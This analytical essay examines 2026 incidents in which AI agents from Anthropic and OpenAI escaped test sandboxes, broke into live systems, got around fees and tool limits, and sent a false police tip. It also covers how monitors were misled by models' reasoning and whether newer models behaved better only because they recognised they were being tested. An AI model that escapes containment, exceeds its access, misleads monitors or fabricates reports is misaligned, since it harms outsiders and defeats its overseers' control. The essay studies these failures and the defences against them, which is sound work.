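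The absolute rates are of little use outside the exercise, because the auditor was actively looking for trouble and nobody knows how often a customer's agent faces an impossible task with unclear limits. Models can also recognize that they are in a simulation, which is hard for any simulation to avoid. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real harm, because the summer's incidents show that Claude could not always tell simulations from real systems.

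A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. Until researchers can separate the two explanations, a low rate of misbehaviour in a test is a poor reason to weaken a barrier.

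### Searching the records

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. Software first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

That is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. The first review had relied on AI too, and it missed a whole set of records. Anthropic also found that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI system that reads it.

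It had run one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the three original incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A company would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

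Auto mode, now the default screening in Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks. Anthropic's separate screening software for hacking would have stopped all three. Neither was running, because both block much of what a hacking test requires.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind, and the next incident may look different. Both companies' results concern past incidents, so they are better evidence that monitoring should have been on than of how much it will catch in future.

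### The METR investigation of Claude

Anthropic signed an eight-week, extendable agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR was to see transcripts from outside the period in question and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic staff, which raised questions about their independence.

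METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026, though it published two other pieces on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

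The published explanation of why Claude acted as it did still comes from Anthropic. The company has released the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check part of that explanation. It also had little to gain from replacing its flattering July account with a harsher one in September. But Anthropic chose which experiments to run, and AI systems graded most of the results. AISI also planned a METR review of its own test and was still settling the scope in August.

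### Do these cases support the access claim?

There is a good argument that the incidents don't support the access claim. That claim concerns systems with modest abilities, but OpenAI's agents were among the most capable hackers anyone had built, and they had instructions to attack something. An agent that books meetings has no such instructions, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that giving its model the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same exercise. On this view, it is unsurprising that a very able system reached real systems after people removed its safeguards and told it to break in.

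This argument seems right for the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face or even to the internet, but they were skilled enough to get both. A weaker system would have stayed in the sandbox. Anyone judging the agents only by the permissions OpenAI had granted would have badly underestimated the damage they could do.

The argument is weaker for Anthropic's cases. The company says Claude used basic techniques and neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerabilities. Two of the models involved were older. Claude did need persistence, since the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the required skill was well below the best available in 2026, and cheaper models will presumably acquire it.

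The connection also determined whether anyone was harmed. In a sealed environment, Opus 4.7 could have spent the same hours looking for the same flag, failed, and received a poor score, but the testers would have had no victim to notify. This clearly illustrates Sienicki and Sienicki's point that identical models carry different risks in different settings, although they had in mind systems that people connect deliberately.

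The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary technical work, where nobody told the models to attack, Mythos 5 tried to get past the sandbox in about 60% of runs. Those tasks were designed to be impossible, but agents meet obstacles in real work too, as PocketOS found. A company that connects an agent to live systems should expect it to meet a task it cannot complete, and should make it easy for the agent to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a clear way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

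In these cases, moderately capable systems were able to harm outsiders once they had a connection, and highly capable systems could create the connection themselves. Isolation is therefore strong protection against moderately capable systems, but it may not contain highly capable ones. The cases do not support the broader claim that permissions make weak systems dangerous.

### The repairs and their price

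Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its hacking tests had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company has since added software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes.

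Outside testers who use a developer's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of rules. The default is a sandbox with no internet connection except a link to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the test begins. They must also confirm that the task can be solved. They should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say there is none, because a false statement about the environment can lead the model to misread what it finds.

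Most of these rules are cheap to follow. To use invented figures, suppose a company has 500 test environments and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. At $100 an hour, a full round of checks would cost $100,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. Repeating the checks before every evaluation would cost more, but software could do much of the work.

After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, though some training tasks were still waiting for manual review.

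Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That effort began in April, before anyone had found the incidents, and most teams had finished by early summer. It therefore shows how much product work the company would give up for security in general, not how it responded to the summer's failures. It also makes the failures harder to blame on an unwillingness to devote resources to security. Anthropic still overlooked its tests, apparently because an exercise involving invented companies seemed harmless.

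OpenAI accepted larger delays. In July it tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and alignment. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Neither company has published a figure for the cost, and both had strong reasons to look responsible while the incidents were in the news.

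According to the cost objection, such restraint will fade as competition resumes. Checks that interfere little with the tests will probably survive. Cutting off the internet is harder to sustain, because a test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model. In August Anthropic still allowed exceptions for evaluations that needed a connection, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

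## Anthropic's decision to cut live internet access from its evaluations

The suspension followed a new set of cases, most of which came from everyday tasks rather than hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude acted on real websites in ways its testers had not intended. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of these sites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than that seen in the summer.

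Everyday tasks test the access claim better because nobody had told these agents to attack anything. They were solving problems that involved finding things online, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. There was also no single faulty barrier to repair, whereas all four of Anthropic's summer incidents came from one outside partner's tests, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Many of the tests in the new review had internet access by design, so that Anthropic could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

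### The false tip

Philadelphia's police department runs PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where anyone can submit information about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, filled in the form for one of the murders listed there. Although it had no information about the case, it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

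The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took little of any detective's time. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police made the case public two days later, the day Anthropic published its report, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* carried their statement.

Haiku's assignment made something like this quite likely. Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, that the model's job was to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The obvious example task for a page that collects tips is to send one. Most people given this assignment would have seen that a made-up tip about a killing could waste detectives' time or distress a family, and would have skipped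 the page. Haiku either missed this or gave it too little weight.

The case supports the access claim well in one respect. Filling in a form takes hardly any ability, and Haiku did not have to break into anything or be given an account with the police. A public form gives everyone with a browser a small amount of write access, so an agent on the open web holds millions of minor permissions that no administrator ever listed. Egress control normally handles this with a list of approved addresses, but nobody can draw up such a list for pages chosen at random.

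The support is also weak because the damage was so slight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents visit ten million pages a year, that one page in 100,000 has a form where a false entry would waste an official's time, and that the agents submit half of those forms. They would send 50 false reports. If spam filters caught four in five and each of the rest took three hours to investigate, officials would lose 30 hours a year. The total would be more worrying if the forms went to a child protection office, where a false report can bring officials to a family's door.

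### The other cases

Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form that Claude should have left alone, which includes the tip and a case in which Claude sent forms to a government website that Anthropic has not named. Anderson says Claude should have stopped before submitting those forms.

In the second category, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the third, it reached data that a fee or an access token was supposed to protect. In the fourth, it got around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency, whose fee Claude did not pay.

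Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents Anthropic found, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had disclosed six runs out of 141,006. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is reasonable, but neither reason applies to totals. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the fault appears once in a thousand runs or once in ten million.

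The list will probably grow. Anthropic's review began in July with hacking tests and then moved on to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The reviewers first looked for anything as serious as the summer's incidents, found nothing, and then searched for milder cases. In October they were still working through a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, along with Anthropic's own use of Claude and the training environments in which it has internet access.

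Anthropic's view that these cases are less serious seems right for the forms. It is harder to check for the university's server, because running commands on someone else's machine can do serious harm and the report gives few details. In September, Anthropic had called the summer's misbehaviour unlikely "in ordinary use". The server case makes that assurance less convincing, even though a test is not quite ordinary use and the consequences were apparently minor.

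Other developers have the same problem. Sizov compares the cases with those of OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while searching for information. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk in one company's models.

### Why Claude kept going

In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Training may have taught it to do this, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a practice task asks for a figure from a database that charges a fee. If the grader doesn't check how the model got the figure, the model earns nothing for stopping at the fee and reporting it, but full marks for getting the figure some other way.

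A rare habit can become common in this way. As an invented example, if 5% of attempts work around the fee at first, and each round of practice raises the odds of doing so by half, about 75% will after ten rounds. This can happen without anyone wanting it. The trainers wanted persistence, which customers also value, but their grading did not distinguish it from trespass.

Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a deliberately misaligned model that Anthropic studied to see what reward hacking can lead to. Reward hacking means earning the reward in training without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the model was more prone than Anthropic's released models to escape sandboxes, attack infrastructure and get around safety controls. It still looked largely normal on broad safety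 tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

The experiment shows that flawed rewards can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in these incidents. Anthropic cautioned that reward hacking was not a confirmed cause of the summer's incidents, and might not be the only one. Among the October cases, reward hacking explains the unpaid fee and the fetch tool fairly well, but it explains the Philadelphia tip poorly because Haiku met no obstacle there. The tip also cannot have come from the training choice that Anthropic regretted in September, because that choice concerned Mythos 5, a much later model. Careless instructions and poor judgment are enough to explain the tip.

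According to Сизов, Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. Сизов notes that these skills are central to Anthropic's case that all kinds of professionals will use agents. The admission is more useful than a single cause would be because it covers both the agent that avoided a fee and the agent that invented a tip, but customers can't learn from it how often to expect either behavior.

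### What Anthropic switched off

Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September the company had already tightened access to its own systems and cut off most outbound internet traffic.

The suspension applied only to evaluations. Customers' agents could still browse, and so could the Claude models that Anthropic's staff use in their work. Training environments with internet access were under review, but the suspension Anthropic announced did not include them.

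| Use of Claude | Part of the October suspension? | Could a copy of the web replace the live one? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | Yes | Often |
| Training environments with internet access | Not as announced | Often |
| Anthropic's own work | No | Seldom |
| Customers' agents | No | Seldom |

According to Rijo, the evaluations will stay offline until Anthropic has confirmed that its new monitoring software catches such behaviour reliably. Anthropic says the software blocked every case in the report in its tests. This result is necessary, but it is fairly weak evidence that the software is reliable. If there were 20 cases, for example, software that misses 14% of such actions would still have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. The engineers also knew beforehand what these cases looked like.

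A perfect score also doesn't account for false alarms. Software that blocked every web form would have stopped the false tip, but it would also have stopped every hotel booking and library renewal. To show that the monitor is reliable, Anthropic would need to publish how much ordinary work the monitor interrupts as well as how much misbehaviour it catches.

The new software has a harder job than the monitor Anthropic described in August, which looked for agents that aggressively probed their test environment, tried to escape it or unexpectedly gained internet access. Haiku did none of these things. It filled in a form on a site its task had sent it to, and the same clicks would have been harmless on a shop's contact page. The new software therefore has to assess what a submission means to the people who receive it.

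The monitor also has to judge an action before the agent takes it. Fortune reported that OpenAI's new tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the system automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. That is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that lasts for days, but a false tip is sent as soon as the agent submits the form. Anthropic's August monitor blocks an action before it runs, which is the right design for forms.

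Сизов's main criticism is that Anthropic found these cases through a retrospective review, which suggests that it did not know in real time what its agents were doing. The 81 days in Philadelphia support this criticism. The criticism also supports the suspension, because a company that cannot yet monitor its agents on the web has good reason to keep them off it. It is less clear why this reasoning should apply only to evaluations.

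### Testing on a copy of the web

Without a live connection, a developer can test browsing only on a copy of the web. One such copy, WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, includes imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum and a site for programming projects. An agent can place orders and delete posts there, and the researchers restore everything afterwards.

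A saved copy of the web can't test whether an agent finds today's train times, because the live web keeps changing. It also lacks the other people who answer messages, buy the last ticket or complain on real sites. The biggest loss is probably variety. Anthropic sent Haiku to random pages, presumably because they contain situations that nobody would think to invent, such as a murder tip line. A team building a practice web might include a shop, a bank and a doctor's surgery but never think of adding a tip line.

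A copy can be much better for measuring misbehaviour, though. Suppose a model sends a false tip in one of every 1,000 visits to such a site. A tester would need about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those visits would take some computing time on a copy, but on the real site they would send about three false tips to the police, so no responsible tester could run them there. On a copy, the tester can also change one thing at a time, such as adding a warning about false reports, and see whether the model stops.

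The results may not carry over to the live web, and they could overstate or understate how safely a model would behave there. A model that recognises a copy may act recklessly because nothing is at stake, or carefully because somebody may be grading it. Training models on copies as well as testing them there adds another risk, because a model that has submitted thousands of forms on copies may have learned that submitting a form has no consequences.

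Developers can give a model the same harmless tasks, such as finding a museum's opening hours, on a copy of the web and on the live web, then compare how well it does. Similar results would suggest that the copy is a good guide to the model's ability. They would be much weaker evidence about its conduct, because the tasks that matter most for conduct are ones nobody should try on a stranger's website.

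Developers have options between a copy of the web and the open web. A read-only connection would have prevented the false tip and the government form submissions while still letting the agent search. It might not have kept Claude from taking paywalled data, since that can be done just by reading. Developers could also pay website owners to take part. For example, a police department could host a test version of its form on its live site and send the entries to a separate inbox. This would restore some of the realism with the owner's consent, although a few hundred owners could not supply the variety of the whole web.

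### Two readings of the decision

One reading is that a developer can isolate its AI systems whenever it wants to, despite competition. Anthropic cut live internet access for a whole class of work because of cases it considered minor, and it lost a useful way to test its products. Browsing is one of the main things agents do for customers, and a company that can't test it on live sites may release a worse product or release it later. The decision is evidence against the view that competition always defeats restraint.

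The other reading is that Anthropic could isolate its tests only because no customer depended on the connection. It kept selling agents that use models from the same family to browse the same web, and these agents presumably visit far more pages than the tests did. If the company's monitoring is not yet good enough for tests, it is fair to ask why the company relies on it for customers' agents.

Anthropic could reasonably answer that a customer usually has a real purpose and is often watching, whereas a test may send an unattended model to random pages. Customers' agents also run with safeguards that some tests leave out. These differences probably make a harmful action less likely on each page, but they may not offset the number of pages customers' agents visit. Nobody outside the company can tell without rates from the October report.

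Responsibility also differs, because Anthropic alone has to explain a false tip sent during a test, whereas the police may blame the customer for one sent by a customer's agent and may never learn which company made the model. A firm that bears only part of the damage has less reason to isolate its agents. Isolation would also be far more limiting for customers' agents, since one that books travel is useless without the web.

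The second reading fits the evidence better, but it puts too much weight on customers. Anthropic could disconnect its evaluations with little loss because a copy could do much of the same work. The same is true of some products customers pay for, such as coding agents and agents that only read and report, so their owners could disconnect them with only a modest loss. The travel agent has no such substitute, and Anthropic's decision is not evidence that anyone would give it up.

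The suspension is also weak evidence about whether isolation lasts, because Anthropic intended it as a stopgap until monitoring can take over. Kulveit and colleagues treat limits on autonomy in general in much the same way. Anthropic would face a harder choice if the monitoring software kept missing things. It would then have to leave its evaluations offline indefinitely, reconnect them and accept some false tips, or explain why its customers' agents should stay on a web that it considers too risky for its own tests.
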